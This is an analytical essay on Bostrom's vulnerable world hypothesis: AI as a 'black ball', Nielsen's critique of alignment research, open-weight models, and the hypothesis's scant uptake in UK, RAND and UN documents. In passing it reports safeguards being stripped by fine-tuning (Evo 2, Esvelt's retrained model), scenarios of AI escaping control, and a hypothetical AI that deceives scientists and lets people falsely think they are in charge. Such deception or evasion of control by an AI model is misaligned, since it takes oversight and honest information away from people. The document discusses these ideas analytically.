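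Elsewhere Bostrom lists AI with biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones as a possible source of a new "safe first strike". AI also makes his "High-tech Panopticon" feasible. Without software to watch the cameras, following one person round the clock would take three people working eight-hour shifts, so the scheme would need more watchers than there are people on Earth.

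The paper already describes AI as both a danger and a means of protection. Later writers have added a third role, in which AI makes discoveries, or draws balls from the urn, faster than people could.

### Is AI itself a black ball?

People who call AI a black ball usually argue that a system much more capable than humans, with its own aims, might permanently take control of the things people need. Such a system meets Bostrom's definition if building it leads to that outcome by default. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls this the most discussed instance of the hypothesis ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

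Nielsen finds the standard objections weak. Some people say that nobody will build AI with its own aims, but firms make money from assistants, trading systems and military robots that act independently. Others say that nobody will give machines much power. Nielsen points to the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike if the country's leaders were dead. According to most accounts, though, a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision, so the example is weaker than he suggests. He also argues that people could find it hard to switch off a harmful AI, as they would a large social media platform, because powerful interests would depend on it.

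The type of vulnerability depends on how the disaster comes about, and so does the remedy.

| How the disaster happens | Type | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers misjudge a system that they would have launched even without rivals | Type-0 | Better tests before launch |
| Developers launch too early for fear of rivals | Type-2a | An enforceable agreement among developers and states |
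| Many firms each hand over a few more decisions, until people can't take control back | Type-2b | Rules that bind every firm |
| Malicious people use cheap AI to make weapons | Type-1 | Policing, limits on access, or defences |

People who agree that AI is a black ball may therefore favor quite different responses to it. The label also obscures a difference between AI and the disasters that Bostrom's hypothesis concerns. Better policing and stronger global governance would avert those disasters, but they would do little to restrain an AI that had already escaped its makers' control. They could help only by stopping people from building it.

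Nielsen's version of the hypothesis fits this use less well than Bostrom's. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. The first superintelligence will probably be enormously expensive, so it wouldn't count. Nielsen admits this but replies that cheap ones would probably follow.

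He also says that his version is more extreme than Bostrom's, because Bostrom doesn't require the technology to be cheap. The two versions differ more than he suggests. He describes Bostrom's black ball as something that inevitably ends humanity, but Bostrom's threshold is 1.2 billion deaths, while Nielsen's is more than 7.2 billion. A reader who finds Nielsen's recipes for ruin implausible therefore doesn't yet have a reason to reject Bostrom's hypothesis.

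### A faster hand in the urn

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025) that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If so, a century's dangers might arrive in a decade too. Nielsen similarly worries that AI that speeds up science might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or would never have found.

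In the simple urn model, drawing the same balls faster doesn't change how many are black. An invented example shows what else has to be true for speed to matter. Suppose the world will make ten dangerous discoveries, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of causing devastation until a defence is ready. The table adds up the years each discovery goes without a defence.

| Pace of discovery | Time to build defences | Total years of exposure | Chance of devastation |
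|---|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years | Ten years each | 100 | 39% |
| One every 2 years | Ten years each, several at once | 100 | 39% |
| One every 2 years | Ten years each, one at a time | 460 | 90% |
| One every 2 years | One year each | 10 | 5% |

In the second row, faster discovery only brings any disaster sooner. It does great harm in the third, where the same institutions have to deal with every threat and a backlog builds up. The tenth discovery stays open for 82 years before they finish dealing with it. In the last row, AI speeds up defence as much as discovery, and the world is much safer than without AI.

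In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) in effect expects the case in the third row. He argues that new threats often call for a response from the whole of society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act. This is plausible for a treaty or a change in building codes, but less clear for a software flaw, which a company can repair in a day once someone has found it. The table fixes the number of discoveries at ten, but Nielsen expects AI to make more.

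In *Which Future?* he now asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. He calls this question the "vulnerable world problem". It improves on the original because people can answer it by degrees and check the answer for a particular date. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but couldn't threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups for far less money. His assessment for 2026 is the least secure of the three because it depends on the disputed evidence about how easy biology has become.

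### Could work on alignment make things worse?

Nielsen's most provocative claim is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Many people who fear AI have gone into this work. He thinks much of it brings the danger closer, for these reasons:

1. The better people understand nature, the more power they have to do both good and harm.
2. Superintelligent AI would deepen that understanding and make it available to people with little skill or money.
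3. Safeguards inside AI systems won't last, because some people will remove them and others will build systems without them.
4. Society's defences improve more slowly than its knowledge of how to do damage.
5. Alignment makes AI more useful and more acceptable, so it speeds all of this up.

If Nielsen is right, an AI that always obeyed people could still lead to catastrophe, because some of those people would want one. He doesn't deny that AI might escape human control, but he thinks people on both sides pay too much attention to that question. Those who find a robot takeover absurd dismiss the whole danger, while those who think it likely work on control and neglect the power that a controlled AI would give its users.

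Nielsen supports the first premise with the example of quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of molecular biology but also to nuclear weapons. He doesn't see how anyone could have had the benefits alone. But physicists in most countries have understood the atomic bomb for decades, and only nine states possess it, largely because fissile material is scarce. Nielsen accepts that this bottleneck has held so far. The premise is therefore most worrying in fields where materials are easy to get, such as biology. He also assumes from the start that a superintelligence could act in the physical world as well as give advice, which removes part of the bottleneck by definition.

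He doesn't claim to know whether deeper knowledge does more good than harm overall. In a note to *Which Future?* he calls that an empirical question about the universe we happen to live in.

### How easily do safeguards come off?

The third premise has the best evidence behind it. Nielsen describes Evo 2, an AI model of biology that the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained on roughly 128,000 genomes. As a precaution, its developers left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The precaution worked at first, and the model performed extremely badly when people prompted it to generate viruses that infect humans.

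The developers also released the model and its training code openly, so anyone with the skill can train it further on the missing viruses. The developers warn in their paper that such training may get around the precaution. Medical companies have a legitimate reason to do this training, because gene therapy uses viruses that can enter human cells without provoking the immune system.

Language models have the same weakness. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which Kevin Esvelt's group retrained an openly available model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. The group concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good their safeguards were.

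The retraining alone cannot establish that conclusion. A model that no longer refuses will answer dangerous questions, but its answers may not be enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and the later trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI. Nielsen would reply that he is writing about superintelligence. As AI becomes more capable, gaps in its knowledge offer less protection, so safety depends more on its refusing to help.

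He also argues more generally that unrestricted systems are intrinsically easier to build than aligned ones. He reasons that "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a clear goal, while safe behaviour depends on rules that people dispute and keep revising. He adds that armed forces and some enthusiasts for open software won't accept an AI that withholds dangerous truths.

A clear goal can still be very expensive to reach. If only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, their safeguards limit what most people can do with AI until others catch up. If unrestricted systems arrive a year later, the safeguards delay widespread access to each dangerous ability by a year. That delay is quite valuable if a vaccine or software repair takes about that long, but of little use if nobody prepares.

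### Testing the charge against alignment research

Nielsen's example for the fifth premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind those people prefer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano played a large part in developing the technique, which made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots. Nielsen thinks it contributed to ChatGPT's success and so to the race that followed. Without RLHF, companies might have found another way to make chatbots presentable, perhaps a little later.

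Whether alignment research does more harm than good depends on quantities that nobody knows. Suppose that without it, the chance of losing control of AI is 20 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe through misuse is 10 per cent. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 72 per cent. Now suppose alignment research cuts the risk of losing control to 5 per cent but raises the risk of misuse by speeding AI up. It does net harm only if the risk of misuse rises above about 24 per cent. Nielsen gives no estimates of this kind, but he says he believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the odds of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

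Two of his points are also in tension. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to sell their products, and he infers that one more researcher adds little. But if the market would replace anyone who left, one more researcher also does little harm. His practical advice still holds, since someone who wants to reduce the danger would probably achieve more in a field that companies don't pay for, such as governance or public defences.

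Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raised a different objection. He argued that if one AI, or one group that controls an AI, is going to dominate the world, everything depends on that AI's aims, so alignment really is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and a well-funded one. He added that the focus on alignment has probably brought such an outcome closer in time but made it less likely to happen.

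This exchange matters for the hypothesis because a single dominant AI would end the semi-anarchic default condition. Nobody else could start a catastrophe unless it allowed them to. Nielsen's argument depends on there being many AI systems under different parties' control, while the case for putting alignment first is strongest if one system dominates.

### Restrict access or build resilience?

In the urn image, a ball can't be put back once it has been drawn. This fits openly released models unusually well, because developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, can't recall the copies.

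One response is to limit control of the most capable AI systems to a few actors. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating advanced AI somewhat like nuclear material and keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In Bostrom's terms, this is mainly a targeted safeguard against a Type-1 danger.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for the opposite emphasis in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, and they prefer resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and repair harm. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud, so the main defence has to be elsewhere, for instance in email filters. They expect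 AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt, which puts their view near the top of the table of discoveries and defences.

Nielsen agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about where the defences belong but disagrees about how much time there is. In *Which Future?* he returns to his example of fire, comparing aligning an AI to trying to make matches safe. Societies instead change everything around the match, an approach he calls "external alignment".

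The analogy is good, although safety matches do exist. They prevent many accidents because they light only on a prepared surface, but they don't stop an arsonist. AI safeguards may likewise help against carelessness and casual misuse but be nearly useless against a determined attacker.

External alignment is expensive. Nielsen cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost another $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 per cent of GDP. That is roughly twice the share of income that Bostrom assumed for putting a freedom tag on everyone. People accept the cost because fire is familiar and the measures developed over a very long time, but nobody has yet had to pay for similar protection against a danger that has only just appeared.

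*Which Future?* also repeats a half-joking observation that high-security laboratory space costs only a small multiple of property in San Francisco, both very roughly $1,000 a square foot. If biological attacks became common enough, a rich city might be able to make all its buildings resistant to germs. The world could not afford to do the same, because 200 square feet at that price for each of eight billion people would cost $1,600 trillion, more than a dozen times world GDP.

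Nielsen argues that anyone can strip the safeguards from open models, but he still favours releasing the best ones, though with low confidence. Outsiders can test an open model far more aggressively than a company's private one, and openness may keep power from concentrating in a few firms. He concedes that it would still concentrate power among people with technical skill. The dispute is therefore partly about how dangerous the models are and partly about whether reckless users or a few unaccountable companies are the greater worry.

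### Protection without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tried to avoid both feared outcomes. In "My techno-optimism" (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralized) accelerationism. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as better ventilation and more secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. The proposal resembles Bostrom's differential technological development but differs greatly from his general conclusion. Nielsen counts it among the efforts that take recipes for ruin seriously, along with his own "coceleration". He used that word in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) to mean advancing safety together with capability.

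Someone has to pay for such efforts. According to Nielsen, markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm quickly and can blame the seller. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fifty-fold in fifty years, partly because the industry loses money on every crash and learns from it. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, as with asbestos, or falls on strangers, as with air pollution. He expects many harms from superintelligence to stay hidden for a long time and to come from collective progress that nobody can attribute to one company. Learning from accidents would work even less well with a black ball, because the industry might not survive the first one.

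He doesn't offer a full programme but develops one idea, surveillance, which he finds wherever people have made something dangerous reasonably safe, from fire to aviation. Like Bostrom, he knows that surveillance gives the watchers power over everyone else, and he wants designs that limit this power mathematically or physically instead of relying on trustworthy officials. For example, a company can already check an encrypted DNA order without reading it, and nuclear inspectors might confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning how it works.

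These methods are suitable when the inspector has a precise question, such as whether an order matches a known pathogen. The Panopticon has to detect plots that nobody has described in advance, and it is much harder to prove that such a search reveals nothing else. Nielsen himself says that current understanding is not enough to build humane values into surveillance, though he finds many of the ideas promising.

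### An AI that keeps secrets

An aligned superintelligence might seem to offer a simpler solution, because its designers could teach it to leave alone any technology that institutions aren't ready for. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction and the danger of mirror life years in advance, so a far more capable mind should be able to foresee such things too.

Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), a blog post replying to Nielsen, draws an unpleasant conclusion from this idea. Suppose people could agree on a measure of welfare, which the post describes as doubtful, and built an AI to maximize it. Because mass death would count heavily against any policy, the AI might hide a discovery that people could use for mass killing, and might even mislead scientists who were getting close to it. It would be managing human abilities more than adding to them. People also value being in charge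 of their own lives, so a considerate AI would let them think they were, much as a parent deliberately loses games to a child.

Interfluidity compares such an AI to a virtuous state with a monopoly on dangerous capabilities, and concludes that people would become its pets. This is Bostrom's general conclusion in another form, since the AI would provide both the preventive policing and the global governance. It also has the same weakness, because the outcome depends entirely on the values of whoever or whatever is in control.

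An AI doesn't have to deceive anyone to be safe, though. It could openly refuse to work on a pathogen and leave people to run their own affairs. Nielsen's third premise is the obstacle, because one system's refusal protects nobody if somebody else has an AI that will do the work. Only an AI that prevented all the others from helping could provide that protection. People who hope for a modest, honest, aligned AI therefore need some other way to deal with AIs that don't refuse.

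### Slowing AI down

Nielsen's recommendations include a "pause or slowdown" and new institutions to govern technology. Under the hypothesis, a slowdown would give people time to build defences. In the example of the ten discoveries, going from one every two years back to one every twenty cuts the chance of devastation from 90 to 39 per cent, because threats no longer queue up. A slowdown in which nobody builds defences would only postpone the threats.

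In 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for a slower pace. A person can support such calls without holding any view about the hypothesis, simply because they fear losing control of one very capable system or want to give workers or courts time to adjust. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could also still oppose a pause, because one that only the more careful developers joined could let a careless rival take the lead, as in Bostrom's endnote.

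## Which parts reached official documents and the wider academic literature?

Someone can call for slower AI development without having read Bostrom, and a government can adopt a safeguard he recommends without having heard of him. To show that his paper had an effect, a document must at least name it or use something distinctive from it. Writers who do so go to very different lengths, which this scale separates:

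1. Citation. The paper appears in the text or the references.
2. Image. The author uses the urn or the black ball.
3. Application. The author uses the hypothesis or the typology to analyse a new case or build a new argument.
4. Endorsement. The author supports one of the paper's recommendations because of its argument.
5. Adoption. A government or another body puts a measure into effect and names the paper as a reason.

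The scale measures what people took from the paper, not how carefully they read it. A critic who spends ten pages refuting Bostrom may still be at step 1. A policy that merely resembles one of his suggestions doesn't count, so rules on screening DNA orders are not at step 5, because they grew out of older practice.

### What a citation count can show

People who write about Bostrom's paper usually describe it as well known or important. Ćirković calls it "widely cited", *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* calls it "influential", and Nielsen (2023) calls it "important". Yet EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed only 14 citations of the paper on 26 July 2025, nearly six years after publication.

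That figure is a minimum because EconPapers concentrates on economics, while most of the argument about the paper has taken place in philosophy, international relations and online essays. The figure also doesn't show which fields the 14 citations come from.

Other indexes can give very different totals for the same author. Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a profile based on the open database OpenAlex, lists about 3,100 citations for 47 of his papers, but other counts of his work exceed 31,000. Part of the gap may arise because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. This tenfold gap doesn't justify multiplying the 14 by ten, because the gap for one article could be much larger or smaller than for a whole career.

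Field labels can also mislead. Rankless classifies 22 of Bostrom's 47 papers as astronomy and astrophysics, although he is a philosopher known for his work on ethics and existential risk.

Even a complete citation count would not show how other works use the paper, which matters most here. A citation from Manheim, who builds on the paper, counts the same as one from Hobson and Corry, who attack it, or from a writer who only mentions it in a list of works on existential risk. The field has also grown, from about 10 studies of global catastrophic and existential risk in 2010 to about 150 in 2023, so a paper could gain more citations every year while a shrinking share of researchers used it.

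### Who used what

The works in the table came from searches for the paper's title and for "black ball", from Ćirković's list of critical discussions, and from references in other works about the paper. Such searches favour English-language pages that anyone can read, and they tend to miss articles that mention Bostrom only in a footnote. Because the works are not a random sample, the table can't show what share of all citing works reached each step.

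| Work | Field | Year | Highest step | What it does with the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | Economics (blog) | 2018 | 1 | Doubts the trend and the case for governance |
| Manheim, *The Fragile World Hypothesis* | Futures studies | 2020 | 3 | Adds a kind of vulnerability |
| Sears, *Existential Security* | International relations | 2020 | 1 | Discusses the policy suggestions |
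| Liedo Fernández and Rueda | Philosophy | 2021 | 1 | Discuss the policy suggestions |
| Cremer and Kemp, *Democratising Risk* | Existential risk studies | 2021 | 1 | Criticize the general conclusion |
| *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* | Forum essay | 2022 | 2 | Turns the urn against surveillance |
| Hobson and Corry, *Existential security* | International relations | 2023 | 1 | Criticize the general conclusion |
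| *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing* | Security studies | 2023 | 2 | Discusses the black ball |
| FBK Magazine | Popular science | 2023 | 2 | Explains the urn and all four types |
| Nielsen | Science and technology (essay) | 2023 | 3 | Develops the hypothesis with new cases |
| Ćirković | Futures studies | In press | 3 | Accepts the problem, faults the urn |

For Liedo Fernández and Rueda, the table relies on Ćirković's description of them as critics of the policy suggestions.

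None of these works reaches step 4. Ćirković comes closest, since he says his two proposals are best read as "additions to, rather than criticisms of, Bostrom's policy framework". But he recommends them partly because they require no instruments that a totalitarian government could misuse, which does not amount to endorsing the Panopticon.

Those who reached step 3 adopted Bostrom's account of the danger but proposed their own remedies. His account has evidently been useful even to people who did not adopt his general conclusion.

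Writers can use the urn image while drawing on even less of the paper. In 2023 the cybersecurity company Zvelo asked in the headline of an article about malware whether AI could be a "black ball from the urn of creativity".

### The House of Lords and extreme risks

Searches of government, parliamentary and international documents, European Union sources and defence foresight papers found no confirmed case of even step 1. There may be some citations, since a single endnote in a report of several hundred pages is easy to miss, but the searches found no official document in which the argument plays a visible part.

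The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) contains no mention of Bostrom, his hypothesis or a black ball. It is the transcript of a hearing on 13 January 2021, at which four witnesses, including Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave evidence on risks from technology. The hearing was a likely place for the hypothesis to come up, because the committee was examining how the British government prepares for extreme risks and its members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who had been writing about threats to civilization since well before Bostrom's paper.

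About two weeks later, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at the same Cambridge centre submitted *Written evidence (RSK0063)* to the committee. Its 56 references include only one work by Bostrom, his 2013 article on existential risk, which they used for a definition. They classified disasters in their own way, by the vital system that fails, how the damage spreads, and the failure to prevent or contain it. They also cited a 2018 article offering "a new typology of existential vulnerabilities". So they already had other tools for what they might have used Bostrom's typology to do.

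Their evidence also covered much less extreme events. They noted that some definitions of a global catastrophe start at 10 million deaths, less than a hundredth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

One of the contributors, Tom Hobson, later joined Olaf Corry in criticizing Bostrom's general conclusion. In the 2021 evidence, the contributors were already cautious about a strong central authority. They asked the committee to weigh political power, inclusiveness, adaptability and brittleness before favouring single global institutions. The concern about brittleness is close to Bostrom's own worry about a "single point of failure", but for this point they cited an article on AI governance.

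In September 2021 the centre wrote to the Cabinet Office about a new national strategy on resilience. Its submission, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), listed Bostrom's articles of 2002 and 2013, but again not the one of 2019. Maas and colleagues suggested that the government explore "tail risk treaties", under which countries would agree in advance to act quickly if early signs of catastrophe appeared. This would partly answer Bostrom's complaint that states negotiate too slowly. Such treaties could work for a collapsing ice sheet that gives decades of warning, but much less well for a dangerous discovery that leaves only days to respond.

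Both documents are evidence from researchers, and neither represents the views of the committee or the government. The committee published its own report that December. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the report quoted Beard's advice that work on future risks should be "transparent, open to challenge, and involve a diverse group of participants". This advice is about procedure and isn't specific to dangerous inventions.

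The committee's main answer was "generalised resilience", as PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarizes the report. The government should prepare all of society to respond to whatever happens, instead of trying to forecast and mitigate one risk after another. Bostrom also argues for a general capacity, because nobody can list the black balls in advance. But he wants to stop disasters before they begin, while the committee's proposal is mostly about coping with them afterwards.

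Resilience is the more useful of the two for a failed power grid or a moderately severe pandemic, but it is of little use if thousands of people can each destroy a city. Maas and colleagues made a related point to the Cabinet Office, stressing prevention for existential risks because these by definition leave no chance of meaningful recovery.

In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Rees said that people were "still in denial" about a set of new "mega-threats" and warned about dependence on vulnerable global networks, such as those that supply food. This warning is closer to Manheim's fragile world than to Bostrom's urn.

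### RAND and the United Nations

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a long report from the US research organization RAND, covers events that could set back civilization worldwide or cause human extinction. It is organized by hazard, and a RAND newsletter lists six: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The researchers found that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

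Asteroids and supervolcanoes have no place in Bostrom's typology, because nobody invented them. The other hazards would be split between several of his types.

The RAND report's recommendations also differ from Bostrom's conclusion. *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, an Argentine university's notice about the report, lists five, and none calls for preventive policing. They include better risk assessment, federally funded research, more international dialogue, and developing plans when "adequate evidence" supports the assessments. Bostrom's view implies that adequate evidence of a black ball may come too late. The report partly allows for this by recommending that planners adapt to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

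At the United Nations, the main route for these ideas was Toby Ord, Bostrom's colleague in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the UN's Human Development Report for 2020 would carry a seven-page piece by him. He observed that the UN already dealt with individual risks, such as nuclear weapons, but had done less on "achieving lasting security from all such risks". The next report included another contribution, Ord (2022), in *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?*

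Ord's goal of lasting security from every such risk is quite close to Bostrom's "general ability" to stabilize civilization. But Ord expressed it in pieces he signed, and the report itself concluded that countries should double down on human development. Wanting lasting security also doesn't commit anyone to worldwide surveillance.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, made a more conventional request of the UN. They argued that it paid too little attention to existential risks, and urged member states to press for action on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, much as they already did on nuclear war and near-Earth objects. Existing institutions would do more, addressing one danger at a time, without a new authority with power over all of them.

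### Why did officials not use it?

Journalists and companies repeat the urn image partly because it is brief. A reader can grasp the black ball in a sentence, whereas the hypothesis depends on special definitions of "devastation" and "semi-anarchic default condition". But brevity does not seem to be the main reason parts of the paper spread, since the image has not turned up in official documents and scholars have also used the harder parts.

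Political risk better explains the lack of endorsements, since no minister would gain much by proposing to require everyone to wear a camera around their neck. In the 2021 Lords session, John Thornhill of the Financial Times asked for more scrutiny of how governments and companies use personal data. He also said that whenever he called for new international institutions, readers told him that multilateralism was dead.

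Public opposition to surveillance isn't absolute, however. Thornhill described public discussions in which people tended to reject facial recognition at first but accepted specific uses, such as finding a murderer in a crowd. The Panopticon is much harder to defend this way because it watches everyone all the time. Even so, an official could cite the hypothesis while rejecting the surveillance, as several scholars have done. Alarming ideas about the future could also be raised in government. Maas and colleagues noted with approval that the Prime Minister had quoted Ord in a speech to the UN, and that Britain had promised in its AI strategy to take the long-term risk from "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously.

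The evidence best supports the third explanation, that officials and their advisers could arrive at similar measures without the hypothesis. The Cambridge researchers used their own classifications, Rees had long-standing concerns of his own, and RAND analysed familiar hazards. Beard told the Lords that before the pandemic, Britain's biosecurity strategy had recommended general preparations, such as stockpiles of protective equipment. The government had concentrated on influenza instead.

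The way governments divide up risks probably also made Bostrom's typology harder to use. Stephen Cave, another witness in the 2021 session, explained that the British government makes one department responsible for each risk it identifies. One department can be responsible for nuclear weapons, but in Bostrom's paper they appear under Types 0, 1 and 2a, and no department is responsible for Type-1 vulnerabilities.

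Beard added that the national assessment looked only at the immediate future, while the hypothesis specifies no time frame. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" also isn't written in the terms officials use. Ćirković points out that the phrase "technology policy" appears in it only once.

It may also be too early. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002, and in 2021 researchers were still defining the idea for a parliamentary committee, using a definition from his later work. The UN's Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks in 2024. If the vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, took as long to reach documents of that kind, it would appear in them around 2041.
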